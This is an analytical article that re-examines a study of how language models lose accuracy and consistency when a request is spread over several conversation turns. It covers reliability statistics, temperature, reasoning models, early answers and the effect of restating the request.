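| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80 → 66 | 60 → 18 | 21 → 48 |
| o3 | 79 → 68 | 58 → 18 | 21 → 50 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78 → 65 | 63 → 14 | 15 → 51 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 74 → 65 | 61 → 17 | 13 → 48 |

The good runs lost 9 to 14 points, while the bad runs lost 40 to 50. Most of the drop in average scores therefore comes from conversations that went badly wrong on requests the same model could often handle.

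Rewording the requests explains little of the increase in unreliability. The six models' average unreliability was 16 in FULL, 19 in CONCAT and 49 in SHARDED.

Laban and colleagues observe that in FULL, the more able models also tended to be more reliable, and they name GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the best on both counts. This fairly describes the extremes, but Scout was as reliable as Gemini 2.5 Pro with an aptitude nine points lower, and Llama 3.3 70B was as reliable as GPT-4.1 with an aptitude of 73.

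These differences nearly disappeared in conversation. The six models' unreliability scores ended up between 47 and 51, too close together to rank, and all 15 models' scores were between 44 and 63. Unreliability grew slightly less for Claude and o3 than for the others, but only because they were less reliable to begin with.

GPT-4.1's bad runs were the best of all 15 models, with a 10th-percentile score of 24. That is only four points above Gemini 2.5 Pro, but ten above DeepSeek R1. Even so, a score of 24 means that its bad conversations mostly failed.

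### What rose by 112 percent

The 112 percent compares two averages over all 15 models. Their mean unreliability was 23.5 in FULL and 49.9 in SHARDED:

(49.9 − 23.5) / 23.5 = 1.12

For the six best-known models, the gap between good and bad runs roughly tripled, from 16.2 points when they had the whole request at once to 49.0 in conversation. The increase across all 15 models was smaller because some of the small models were already erratic when they had the whole request. The gap went from 49 to 56 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 47 to 48 for OLMo 2. OLMo 2 was an exception to the general finding because it did worse in conversation without becoming noticeably less reliable. Its score fell from 67 to 50 in good runs and from 20 to 2 in bad ones.

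The headline loss of 39 percent is an average of the individual models' losses, but the 112 percent rise in unreliability is the change in the overall mean. Averaging each model's own percentage rise would give about 150 percent. Neither method is wrong, but a percentage rise depends so heavily on the starting value that the plain figures, 16 and 49 for the six models, are more informative.

Handa and Azad found the same pattern in a milder form when they tested question answering with document search. Unreliability rose by 47 percent from single questions to conversations, while the best runs stayed fairly stable.

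The researchers define reliability as 100 − U, so the average reliability of the 15 models fell from 76.5 to 50.1. That is a drop of about 35 percent, not the 112 percent in the Windows Central headline. The headline also says that chatbots "get dumber", but the article explains that the models hadn't become dumber and correctly reports the small loss of aptitude. The Decoder had reported the two figures correctly when the study was new.

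Unreliability is not the same as the error rate. 112.ua's *Study Finds AI Chatbots Make Twice as Many Errors in Extended Conversations* reports that the error rate "more than doubles", then that accuracy falls from 90 to 65 percent, which would mean errors rise from 10 to 35 percent, or three and a half times as many. On the four right-or-wrong tasks, the six best-known models went from about 8 percent errors to about 45 percent, more than five times as many, so "twice as many errors" understates the increase.

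### How much ten runs can tell

Ten runs are few for estimating a 10th or 90th percentile, because the estimate depends on the one or two most extreme scores. This is a bigger problem for the four tasks scored as right or wrong, where a percentile can jump from 0 to 100, than for captions and summaries, which are scored on a sliding scale.

The formulas don't specify how to calculate a percentile that falls between two runs. The usual method is to interpolate between the neighbouring scores. A request that the model solves in nine runs out of ten then has an unreliability of 10, and a request that it solves in two to eight runs has an unreliability of 100. For these tasks, unreliability is therefore close to a count of the requests on which the model succeeded at least twice and failed at least twice.

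Aptitude is just as coarse. Two successes in ten runs are enough for a full 100.

The table below shows the average results expected from ten independent runs of a right-or-wrong request at different true success rates, calculated with the same interpolation.

| True success rate | Average aptitude | Average unreliability |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 12 |
| 80% | 100 | 65 |
| 40% | 96 | 96 |
| 20% | 65 | 65 |
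| 5% | 12 | 12 |

A model whose success rate on a request fell from 95 to 40 percent would lose only about four points of aptitude. The decline would appear almost entirely as unreliability, even though most users would now get a wrong answer. The "minor loss in aptitude" that Laban and colleagues describe is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. A loss of 9 to 14 points isn't trivial, because aptitude falls that far only if the models went from usually succeeding to almost never succeeding on a fair number of requests, or if their best captions and summaries got much worse.

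For the same reason, part of the increase in unreliability follows from the lower averages. A model that is right half the time can vary much more between runs than one that is right 95 percent of the time. It could also fail on the same half of the requests every time, as in the "lost aptitude" case, without becoming more unreliable. But results normally vary somewhat between runs, so a large fall in average performance on right-or-wrong tasks will usually increase unreliability.

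Even so, a jump from 16 to 49 is far too large to be due to chance. The estimate for any single request is rough, but each model's figure is an average over about 600 requests (about 500 for the two models that skipped Summary), so much of the noise cancels out.

However, the exact values depend on the number of runs, so they aren't comparable between studies. Handa and Azad used five runs per question. When answers are scored right or wrong, the interpolation described above gives an unreliability of 60 if one run out of five differs from the rest, but 10 if one out of ten does.

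Counting the successful runs for each prompt avoids some of these difficulties. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tested 18 more recent models on 544 prompts, giving each prompt in a single message and running it six times. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of prompts correctly in a single run. A much stricter score requires a model to get four related prompts right in four runs each. Averaged over the models, about half of the shortfall on that score came from prompts a model never solved in six runs, and the rest from prompts it solved in only some runs. Models were therefore still inconsistent in late 2026, even when they received everything in one message.

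### Lowering the temperature

Laban and colleagues tested whether lowering the temperature from the main experiment's 1.0 would make results less erratic. They used 40 requests, ten from each of the right-or-wrong tasks, and ran each one 20 times per setting to get better percentile estimates. They tested only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, neither of which is among the six models compared here. In SHARDED, they varied the simulated user's temperature as well as the model's.

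The table gives the unreliability of the two models at three temperatures.

| Condition | GPT-4o at 1.0 | at 0.5 | at 0 | GPT-4o-mini at 1.0 | at 0.5 | at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FULL | 17.8 | 8.0 | 2.8 | 16.0 | 15.0 | 6.8 |
| CONCAT | 20.2 | 17.8 | 5.8 | 20.2 | 17.8 | 9.5 |
| SHARDED, user at 1.0 | 41.0 | 43.8 | 31.8 | 49.8 | 46.8 | 51.0 |
| SHARDED, user at 0.5 | 39.5 | 40.8 | 31.8 | 31.7 | 34.0 | 40.5 |
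| SHARDED, user at 0 | 35.8 | 38.0 | 29.7 | 38.5 | 28.0 | 30.5 |

A temperature of 0 made GPT-4o almost perfectly consistent when it received the complete request. Its unreliability was 2.8, which corresponds to clearly mixed results on roughly one request in 40. In conversation, with both the model and the simulated user at a temperature of 0, its unreliability was still 29.7, or about 11 or 12 requests in 40.

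Laban and colleagues conclude that lowering the temperature is ineffective in conversations. This is slightly too strong for GPT-4o, whose unreliability fell by 17 to 22 percent, depending on the user's temperature. They see no improvement for GPT-4o-mini at any user temperature, although its unreliability did drop from 38.5 to 30.5 when the user's temperature was 0. With only 40 requests, differences of a few points mean little, and the irregular values for GPT-4o-mini look like noise. The gap between about 3 and about 30 doesn't look like noise.

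A model can give different replies to the same prompt even at a temperature of 0, where it always picks the most probable next token. Rounding in the computer's arithmetic can vary slightly between runs, and when two tokens are almost equally probable, this can change which one the model picks. The rest of the reply then builds on that token.

In FULL, the damage ends with that one reply. In a conversation, every later reply depends on the whole exchange so far, including what the model wrote earlier. Suppose that in one run of the snowball problem the model first asks how many snowballs Jay needs, and in another it assumes 50 and starts calculating. The simulated user answers 60 in the first run, but may mention the melting instead in the second. The model then has different facts to work with in each run, and in the second it also has its own wrong number. Models often keep building on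 such early mistakes. Laban and colleagues call these "cascading deviations".

Some of the unreliability in SHARDED comes from the simulated user, since the wording and order of the shards can change from run to run. The temperature experiment suggests that the user's share is minor. With the model's temperature at 1.0, lowering the user's from 1.0 to 0 reduced GPT-4o's unreliability from 41.0 to 35.8 and GPT-4o-mini's from 49.8 to 38.5.

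Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that models get lost because they fill the gaps in vague messages with what a typical user would want, and then competently solve the wrong problem. They reject unreliability as the root cause. This doesn't conflict with the measurements, because unreliability here is only a measure of how much scores vary between runs. A model that guesses the user's meaning correctly in one run and wrongly in the next will measure as highly unreliable, however well it carries out each guess.

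### The researchers' standard for a reliable model

Laban and colleagues propose that a reliable model should have an unreliability below 15 in conversation and about the same aptitude as with a complete request, both at the ordinary temperature of 1.0. They don't explain why they chose 15. On right-or-wrong tasks with ten runs, this limit means that fewer than about 15 percent of requests may have clearly mixed results.

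All 15 models are far above the unreliability limit of 15 in SHARDED. Command A has the lowest score at 44, and GPT-4.1 has the lowest of the six at 47. Even in FULL, only Gemini 2.5 Pro, Scout, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B were below 15. To meet the standard, a model would therefore have to be about as reliable in conversation as the most reliable models were with a complete request.

Models can work over several turns without becoming much less reliable. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) applied adapted versions of the same measures to AI systems that diagnose the root causes of faults. With a weaker model, Luna, agents that worked over several turns solved 10 to 11 percentage points more cases at least once than a single reply did, and were about equally unreliable. With a stronger model, Sol, unreliability fell from 32–36 to 7 or 8.

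Sol's figures are below the limit of 15, but they come from only three runs per case. If a model solves a case 80 percent of the time, three runs will have mixed results about 48 percent of the time, whereas ten runs would give an average unreliability of 65. The task also differs, because an agent that can look up evidence doesn't have to wait for a user to mention the next condition.

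## Whether reasoning helped o3 and DeepSeek R1

o3 and DeepSeek R1 lost about as much in conversation as the other models. On average the two kept 62.5 percent of their FULL scores, while the other 13 kept 60.8 percent. Laban and colleagues conclude that extra thinking doesn't, on its own, help a model plan its way through a conversation. The scores fit that conclusion, but the experiment was a weak test of it, mainly because no model ran both with and without thinking.

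There were good reasons to expect thinking to help. In the snowball problem, a reasoning model could first list what the answer depends on, such as how fast Jay works and how many snowballs he needs, and ask for anything missing instead of guessing. When the user later mentions the melting, the model could redo the whole calculation in its thinking rather than patch its old answer. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, reasoning tokens help a model plan, inspect alternatives and "recover from ambiguity".

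Little of this is visible in the results. In four of the six tasks, the models mostly attempted a complete answer on the first turn, and the researchers don't mention o3 or R1 as exceptions. The timing of the first attempt varied enough to analyse only on Code and Math. There, o3 averaged 21.0 when it first answered in the opening fifth of a conversation and 68.0 when it waited until the last fifth. Only two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2, scored lower than o3 after such early attempts. R1 averaged 39.5 after the earliest attempts and did best, at 66.4, when it first answered in the fourth fifth. Timing may not be the whole cause, because some requests may both invite early guesses and be harder. But it is clear that reasoning didn't let either model recover from most of its early guesses.

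### The two models against the other 13

The table compares o3 and R1 with the other models. The second row is calculated from the same scores as the first, but uses CONCAT instead of FULL as the baseline.

| Measure | o3 | R1 | Mean of the two | Mean of the other 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retained share, against FULL | 64.1 | 60.8 | 62.5 | 60.8 |
| Retained share, against CONCAT | 65.0 | 59.1 | 62.1 | 63.8 |
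| Unreliability in SHARDED | 50 | 51 | 50.5 | 49.8 |

o3 and R1 led the other 13 models by 1.7 points in the share of their FULL scores they kept, which is about half the gap between o3 and R1. When the comparison is with CONCAT scores instead, the two reasoning models trail the others. The other 13 also include several small models that did badly. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 kept an average of 64.6 percent of their FULL scores, slightly more than o3 and R1.

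Reasoning didn't give o3 and R1 the same pattern of strengths across tasks. In conversation, R1 scored 70.9 on Code compared with o3's 53.0, but o3 scored higher on Actions, with 60.2 compared with R1's 47.5.

o3's retained share also owes something to an oddly low starting score. In FULL, o3 solved 81.6 percent of the Math problems and R1 solved 95.5 percent. Even GPT-4o-mini solved 88.1 percent. o3's SHARDED score of 63.1 is 77.3 percent of its FULL score, but if o3 had started at R1's level, the share would be

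63.1 / 95.5 = 66.1 percent.

That change alone would lower o3's overall share from 64.1 to 62.2.

The correction may go too far, though. If o3 lost marks for a reason unrelated to conversation, such as how it formatted its answers, the same fault would probably have lowered its SHARDED score too, and 77 percent would be about right. o3 scored 80.0 in CONCAT, so the problem wasn't limited to the original wording. Laban and colleagues don't discuss it.

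### Longer replies as an explanation

The two reasoning models' replies were on average 33 percent longer than those of the other models, and longer replies tend to contain more assumptions. Laban and colleagues suggest this is why reasoning didn't help, since a model that rereads the conversation may confuse what it assumed with what the user asked for. In the snowball problem, a long first reply might assume a target of 50 snowballs, a break for lunch and some help from the sister, and each of these assumptions could carry over into later answers.

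The researchers are right to call this a potential root cause, because their evidence on length compares each model only with itself. They sorted the ten conversations each model had about each request by average reply length. On five of the six tasks, the conversations with the longest replies scored lower than those with the shortest. GPT-4.1 may well do worse when it writes more than usual, but a model that always writes more than GPT-4.1 won't necessarily do worse than GPT-4.1.

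Even within one model, it is unclear whether long replies cause low scores or result from conversations that have already gone wrong. In those conversations, the model may write more because it is repeating earlier code or explaining a correction. The effect is also modest: averaged over the six tasks, the longest fifth of conversations scored about 5 points below the shortest, while o3's mean score fell by 27 points from FULL to SHARDED.

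Another problem with this explanation is that o3 and R1 didn't do worse than the other models, so there is no extra loss to explain. Long replies could account for the result only if thinking helped and the longer replies cancelled the benefit. That could be true, but the researchers didn't measure either effect separately. To do so, they would have needed to test the same model with thinking on and off, ideally with some control over how much it wrote.

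The 33 percent is also hard to interpret because it averages only two models, and the paper gives no figure for either one. It most likely covers only the visible replies, since a model's thinking is often several times as long as its answer, and counting it would have produced a much larger difference. o3 and R1 also had a higher token limit, but that probably mattered little because the researchers seldom saw a model exceed the lower one.

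### Gemini also reasoned by default

A more basic flaw in comparing two reasoning models with 13 others is that at least two of the 13 were reasoning models too. According to Google's developer guide *Gemini thinking*, Gemini 2.5 Pro automatically adjusts when and how much it thinks, and users can't turn thinking off. Gemini 2.5 Flash also thinks by default, though developers can turn this off. Laban and colleagues left every setting except temperature and reply length at its default, so both models should have been thinking during the experiment.

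The guide describes the models a few months after the experiment, and Google may have changed some details by then. But Google Cloud already documented a default of up to 8,192 thinking tokens for both in May 2025, the month of the preprint.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also had a thinking mode, but it was almost certainly off in this experiment. Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025), published when the model was released in February 2025, described it as a mode users could turn on or off. Laban and colleagues used Claude through Amazon Bedrock, where developers have to add a thinking setting and a token budget to the request to turn it on, according to AWS's *Extended thinking*. The researchers mention no such setting, and they gave Claude the 1,000-token limit they used for models without thinking.

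The table regroups the 15 models by whether they thought by default.

| Group | Mean retained share | Mean unreliability in SHARDED |
|---|---|---|
| o3, R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.8 | 51.5 |
| The other 11 models | 60.0 | 49.4 |
| The other 11 without the five smallest or oldest | 62.7 | 47.0 |

The last row leaves out Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2, Phi-4, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. The remaining six models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 3.3 70B and Command A) are a fairer match for the thinking models.

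With the Gemini models in the right group, models with thinking look slightly better on average score and slightly worse on reliability. Their advantage in retained share over the six stronger models is only 1.1 points, too little to mean much with groups this small and varied. The corrected grouping supports the researchers' main observation that models with thinking also got lost. It rules out a large benefit shared by all four, but other differences between the models could easily hide a moderate benefit or harm.

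GPT-4.1 and o3, which OpenAI released two days apart, are the closest the study has to a matched pair of models without and with reasoning. o3 kept slightly more of its FULL score in conversation, but GPT-4.1 had the higher mean score there, 49.0 against 43.3. The two models differ in much more than reasoning, so the comparison can't isolate its effect. DeepSeek built R1 on an earlier model, V3, which would have allowed a closer comparison, but the study didn't include V3.

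Claude 3.7 Sonnet offered the cleanest test, since Anthropic describes thinking as a mode of the same model. Running the conversations again with thinking on would have shown what thinking added. The researchers estimated that the whole experiment cost about $5,000, so one more run would probably have been affordable, even with the extra tokens thinking uses.

The researchers didn't vary the amount of thinking in o3 or R1. OpenAI lets developers choose low, medium or high effort for its reasoning models, with medium as the default. The o3 results therefore describe one setting and don't show whether more thinking would have made the conversations better or worse.

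### Token limits and discarded thinking

If Gemini 2.5 Pro was thinking, the limit of 1,000 tokens per reply could have been a problem. The output limit covers both thinking and visible text, according to a reply to a Gemini 2.5 Flash user in *Incomplete text output*, a thread on Google's developer forum. In another thread there, *Regression bug in 2.5 family*, a user set a limit of 100 tokens for 2.5 Pro, which used 99 of them for thinking and returned an empty reply.

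A limit of 1,000 tokens is less drastic, but it is far below the 8,192 thinking tokens Google allowed by default. If the limit covered both thinking and the reply, Gemini would sometimes have run out of tokens in the middle of a function, or before it wrote anything. In SHARDED, the model has all the information only when it replies to the last shard, so if that reply were empty, it would have no other chance to answer with all the information.

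Judging by its FULL scores, Gemini's thinking probably didn't use up the limit often, at least when it received the whole request at once. It solved 97.4 percent of the Code problems and 97.3 percent of the Database problems in FULL. On Summary, which requires up to 300 words plus citations, it had the best FULL score of the 13 models that did the task. Either Gemini thought briefly on these tasks or the limit didn't apply to its thinking in the way the forum threads describe.

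Replies could still have been cut off in conversations, because a confusing history may lead to longer thinking. A shortage of tokens might have contributed to Gemini's collapse on Actions, but it isn't needed to explain a collapse of that size, since Claude did even worse on that task, almost certainly without thinking. Laban and colleagues don't say how they handled Gemini's thinking. Microsoft has published the test code, so others should be able to check.

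The paper also doesn't specify whether a model's thinking was kept after each turn. Google says that in ordinary chat, Gemini has no access to its thoughts from previous turns. OpenAI's reasoning models also discarded their reasoning tokens after each reply. R1 writes its thinking as plain text, so the researchers could have left it in the conversation or removed it.

This complicates the idea that thinking helps a model revise. Suppose a model's thinking includes a note that the user hasn't said how many snowballs Jay needs, so it will try 50, and the model then replies "two and a half hours". On the next turn the note is gone, and the model has to work out from its own reply which part was a guess. Keeping the thinking would preserve the note, but it would also fill the conversation with rejected ideas and trial calculations. Either way, a reasoning model would have a problem that doesn't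 arise in FULL, where there is only one reply.

### Tests that switch thinking on and off

In 2026, several teams compared the same model with thinking on and off, which the original study did not do. Most of them used other kinds of conversation instead of requests split into shards, so their results show how thinking affects multi-turn conversations in general.

*Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), the broadest of these tests, found that the benefit of reasoning depends on the skill. It compared 11 model families on six skills, and five families could run with thinking on or off. Thinking generally brought larger gains in memory, carrying out instructions and locating information, but it made almost no difference to the skill labelled "action suppression". Kimi K2.5 improved overall but got worse at synthesis.

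A model that answers before it has all the facts is also failing to suppress an action. Although the tests differ, the lack of improvement on action suppression is consistent with o3 and R1 being no better than the other models at recovering from early answers.

*Hy-MultiTurn* also has evidence that thinking doesn't stop a model's own earlier replies from hurting its performance. In one group of tests, models with thinking on did worse when the history contained their own replies than when it contained replies supplied by the researchers. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a successor of R1, scored 73.5 with its own replies and 80.5 with supplied ones, and Kimi K2.5 scored 43.0 and 73.0. The researchers attribute the difference to drift, in which errors in a model's own replies gradually move it away from the true state of the conversation.

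*UniDial-EvalKit* (2026) found similarly mixed results with two mid-sized open models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen-3.6-27B, on seven existing multi-turn tests. Thinking helped with logical deduction and with safety problems that unfold over several steps, but it made the models harder to keep to strict output requirements. That could lower scores in a test like Laban's, where a program marks the answer and a correct idea in the wrong form can score zero.

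Thinking seems to matter even less for how pleasant a conversation feels. *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026) tested models of the Gemma-4 family and found that switching thinking on changed the ratings for subjective qualities by at most 0.10, with the smaller model's empathy rating falling slightly. Thinking did bring gains with one of the benchmark's two sets of user profiles. The researchers suggest that reasoning helps a model track facts and intentions, which users don't necessarily experience as a better conversation.

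Switching thinking off doesn't always stop a model from reasoning, which is a problem for all such comparisons. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) examined six models on yes/no, multiple-choice and open-ended questions. With thinking off, the models mostly gave bare answers to the yes/no questions, but they wrote out more reasoning on the multiple-choice questions and the most on the open-ended ones. Simply telling a model to work step by step could also bring back visible reasoning while thinking was still off.

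On open-ended tasks, then, comparing a model with thinking on and off is partly a comparison of hidden and visible reasoning. This also applies to the original study. GPT-4.1 has no separate thinking stage, but it could still work through a snowball problem in its reply. That reasoning stays in the conversation, where the model can reread it on the next turn, whereas Gemini's hidden thinking is not carried over.

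The timing of a model's reasoning may matter as much as whether it reasons at all. Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Geometry of Divergence* that unnecessary reasoning adds noise to a conversation and that current reasoning models don't adapt their effort to each turn. They looked for turns at which a conversation was about to fail, using Math and Code requests from Laban's sharded set and customer-service tasks from the τ-Bench benchmark. They used Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, which can switch thinking on and off, and Llama-3.1-8B.

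The method relies on a model's hidden state, the list of numbers it computes internally while it processes text. If *h*ₜ is the hidden state at the end of the user's message on turn *t*, the change since the previous turn is

*v*ₜ = *h*ₜ − *h*ₜ₋₁

and the researchers measure how far two successive changes point in the same direction:

κₜ = (*v*ₜ · *v*ₜ₋₁) / (‖*v*ₜ‖ ‖*v*ₜ₋₁‖)

κₜ is near 1 when the state keeps moving in the same direction and near −1 when it has reversed. Failed conversations had more reversals. Their average κ was 0.047 lower than that of successful conversations on Math and 0.148 lower on Code. A second measure, of whether the states spread out or contract over the conversation, also differed between successes and failures on both tasks. These are differences between group averages, and the smaller one in particular is weak evidence about any single conversation.

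Liang and colleagues then used the two measures to trigger thinking only on turns where failure seemed close. On τ-Bench, this raised the success rate from 24.1 to 39.6 percent and reduced token use by 11.2 percent. That is a much clearer benefit than any in the comparison of o3 and R1 with the other models. But τ-Bench gives the model tools for looking up orders and reservations, and a model can't look up a condition that only the user knows. The gain therefore doesn't show that well-timed thinking would improve results in sharded conversations.

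A model may also reason its way to the right conclusion without changing its answer. Barlark's *Your Assistant Remembers Everything You Said and Believes None of What Happened Since* (2026) describes a paper on nine assistants and users whose preferences change because of an event in their lives. According to this account, more thinking didn't solve the problem, and models that correctly worked out what the event meant were no more likely to act on it. A language model wrote the account, so it is useful for finding the research but is not good evidence in itself.

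Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) took a different approach in *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*. They trained models on sharded GSM8K problems to keep a short memory and rewrite it as the conversation proceeds, instead of rereading the whole conversation. This significantly improved accuracy over several turns. It also improved results on harder mathematics and on questions about long texts, which weren't part of the training. The trained models also beat models trained on full histories when both received the full history. In the snowball problem, such a memory could hold the target of 60 and the rate of 20 an hour without the premature answer of three hours.

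## Why performance fell, and what repeating the request repaired

In one of the simulated conversations, the user asks for the total calorie count of Andrew's pastries without describing them. Instead of requesting details, Llama 3.1 8B makes up four kinds: a chocolate croissant, a raspberry mille-feuille, a hazelnut tiramisu strip and an apple square. The user then mentions 200 mini cinnamon rolls. The model adds them to its list as a fifth kind, assumes 85 calories each and gets 17,000. On the next turn it adds 300 mini blueberry muffins as a sixth kind, assuming 120 calories each.

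The user now explains that a mini pastry has about a third of the calories of a normal one, and the model recalculates the pastries it invented. The last two messages supply the real values, 600 calories for a normal cinnamon roll and 450 for a normal muffin. The model correctly works out

200 × 200 = 40,000 calories for the rolls

and, one turn later,

300 × 150 = 45,000 calories for the muffins,

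but it never adds the two. Its final answer is 45,000, and the correct answer is 85,000.

Laban and colleagues include this conversation as an illustration. Llama 3.1 8B is one of the weakest of the 15 models, so the six best-known ones probably fail less clumsily. But the researchers link the drop in every model's performance to four behaviours, and this conversation shows traces of each. The model answers before it has the information it needs, its answers get longer as it carries over old material, it gives most weight to the latest message, and it writes too much.

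### Early answers

The researchers grouped the Code and Math conversations by when the model first attempted an answer. Across all 15 models, the average score was 30.9 when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth.

| Model | First fifth | Second fifth | Third fifth | Fourth fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 33.9 | 52.7 | 60.6 | 69.0 | 78.6 |
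| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1 | 45.7 | 53.5 | 64.6 | 63.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 29.2 | 35.6 | 55.3 | 68.0 | 71.6 |
| o3 | 21.0 | 37.9 | 51.9 | 58.4 | 68.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 39.5 | 43.1 | 53.5 | 66.4 | 50.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 39.8 | 36.8 | 51.0 | 57.9 | 64.8 |

Laban and colleagues write that every model scored higher when its first attempt came later in the conversation. This is true when comparing the first column with the last, but not at every step. R1 falls from 66.4 to 50.2 in the last fifth, Gemini drops slightly there, and Scout does a little worse in the second fifth than in the first. The paper doesn't give the number of conversations in each group, so R1's last figure may come from only a few.

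The proposed explanation is that assumptions in an early answer conflict with what the user says later. This is plausible, but the figures don't prove it. Harder requests may lead to earlier guesses, and the grouping itself may create part of the pattern.

A conversation ends with the first correct answer, so a model that was right on its first attempt always made that attempt on the last turn. If the researchers measured progress by the number of turns a conversation actually had, all such successes landed in the last group. A guess on the first turn fell within the first fifth only if the conversation lasted at least five turns, which required the model to go four turns without a correct answer. The researchers don't explain how they measured progress, but this bias would be smaller if they used the planned number of shards.

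In the main results, R1 averaged about 69 on Code and Math, and Gemini averaged about 66. Both averages are higher than the model's score in any of the five groups. An average can't be higher than all of its parts, so the groups must leave out some conversations or weight the two tasks differently.

Differences between the tasks offer some separate support. On Database and Actions, where models mostly answered at once, the six best-known models' mean SHARDED scores were 39 and 54 percent of their FULL scores. On Code and Math, where models sometimes waited, the figures were 71 and 74 percent. But the tasks also differ in other ways, including how the grader treats partial answers.

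### Growing answers, neglected turns and long replies

The average answer to a Code request in FULL was 706 characters long, and the average database query was 118. First attempts in conversation were about as long, but attempts tended to get longer as the conversation went on. The final attempts were 20 to 300 percent longer than answers to a complete request. Laban and colleagues call this "answer bloat" and suggest that models patch their old answers when they should discard the wrong parts.

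Selection could explain some of this growth. A sixth attempt exists only if the first five failed and the request had enough shards, and such requests may need longer code anyway. The researchers therefore also compared only correct answers. Correct programs averaged 850 characters in conversation, 27 percent more than the 668 in FULL, and correct database queries averaged 129 and 113. The requests that models still solve in conversation are presumably the easier ones, which should have shorter solutions, so selection probably doesn't explain these differences. The comparison shows that models carry unnecessary material along, but not that this material makes them fail, since all of these answers were correct.

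The evidence that the models neglected some turns comes from their citations in the Summary task. After two turns, the models cited the documents from both turns about equally, at 48 and 49 percent. After eight turns, the citations were spread as follows:

| Turn in which the documents arrived | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of citations (%) | 13 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 20 |

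The remaining 5 percent of citations were to documents that didn't exist. An even split would have given each turn about 12 percent, so the first turn's share was barely above even. The clearest pattern is that the newest documents were cited most, and those from the second and third turns least. Differences in relevance can't explain this because the researchers assigned documents to turns at random, which makes this the best controlled of their four measurements.

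The effect was weaker in the stronger models, but the paper has no figures for individual models. It is also uncertain how much the effect hurt performance. Each important insight appears in three documents, so a model can overlook one of them and still report the insight.

Average scores differed little between conversations with the shortest replies and those with the longest, but the gap was larger on some tasks. On Database, conversations with the shortest replies averaged 43.8 and those with the longest averaged 31.3. On Code, the averages were 55.3 and 42.5.

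On Actions, by contrast, the shortest replies scored lowest, at 41.5, and replies of medium length scored highest, at 54.2. One reason may be that the grader gives no credit for a reply that contains only the newest call.

### Two turns or eight

To test whether the number of shards matters, Laban's team took 31 requests with eight shards each and had GPT-4o merge the shards to make versions with two to seven. The one-shard version was the bulleted list from CONCAT. The team ran GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini ten times on each version. "Bad runs" are again the 10th-percentile scores.

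| Number of shards | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, bad runs | 81 | 38 | 45 | 26 | 29 | 26 | 23 | 19 |
| GPT-4o, unreliability | 19 | 49 | 46 | 65 | 65 | 62 | 68 | 71 |
| GPT-4o-mini, bad runs | 58 | 23 | 13 | 16 | 13 | 10 | 10 | 13 |
| GPT-4o-mini, unreliability | 32 | 45 | 65 | 58 | 53 | 59 | 56 | 56 |

In both models, the bad runs got much worse as soon as there were two turns. GPT-4o's unreliability kept rising with more shards, from 49 with two to 71 with eight, and the scores of its bad runs fell from 38 to 19. GPT-4o-mini's unreliability shows no clear trend after three shards. The researchers conclude that the number of shards makes no major difference and that only giving everything at once helps, which fits GPT-4o-mini better than GPT-4o.

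The press claim that chatbots get worse "the longer you talk" therefore has some support, at least for GPT-4o. The support is partial because every version contained the same information and even the longest had just eight shards. The experiment also used only 31 requests. Each one that changes from consistent to clearly mixed results adds about three points to unreliability, so about seven such changes would account for the rise from 49 to 71.

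Requests with eight shards are also more complex than the usual three to five, and splitting one in two still leaves several conditions in each half. The jump at two turns may be smaller for simpler requests.

Spreading a task over several turns doesn't always hurt performance. The researchers also had the same two models translate 30 German texts of ten sentences each. In conversation, the models received two sentences per turn and translated everything so far. GPT-4o scored 35.9 in FULL and 40.9 in conversation, and GPT-4o-mini scored 41.7 and 42.1. A new sentence hardly changes the translation of the earlier ones, whereas the melting in the snowball problem changes the whole calculation. Models seem to get lost mainly when new information forces them to revise what they have already written.

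### Repeating the request

If models did badly because they forgot earlier messages, reminding them should solve the problem. Laban's team tried two kinds of reminder on the four right-or-wrong tasks. In one, after the last shard, the user sends a final message telling the model that its earlier answers were wrong and listing all the shards again. In the other, the user repeats all the earlier messages on every turn before adding a new shard.

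| Model | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED | Restated at the end | Restated every turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 | 65.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 | 61.8 |

Restating everything at the end recovered about half of GPT-4o's loss:

(76.6 − 59.1) / (93.0 − 59.1) = 0.52

Restating the request on every turn recovered only 18 percent of the lost performance. For GPT-4o-mini, a final restatement recovered 44 percent and restating on every turn recovered 31 percent. The final restatement worked better, but a real user can't know in advance which message will be the last one needed.

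That final message contains the same information as a CONCAT request. The main difference is the failed conversation above it, so the comparison shows how much that conversation gets in the way. GPT-4o failed in 40.9 percent of its SHARDED runs, and the restatement rescued 17.5 points of these, or 43 percent of the failures. In CONCAT it failed only 9.1 percent of the time. Even if all of those failures fell on the same difficult requests, a fresh chat would have rescued at least

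(40.9 − 9.1) / 40.9 = 78 percent.

Forgetting, including neglect of the middle turns, therefore explains at most part of the drop in performance. When each new message to GPT-4o repeated all the requirements given so far, most of the drop remained.

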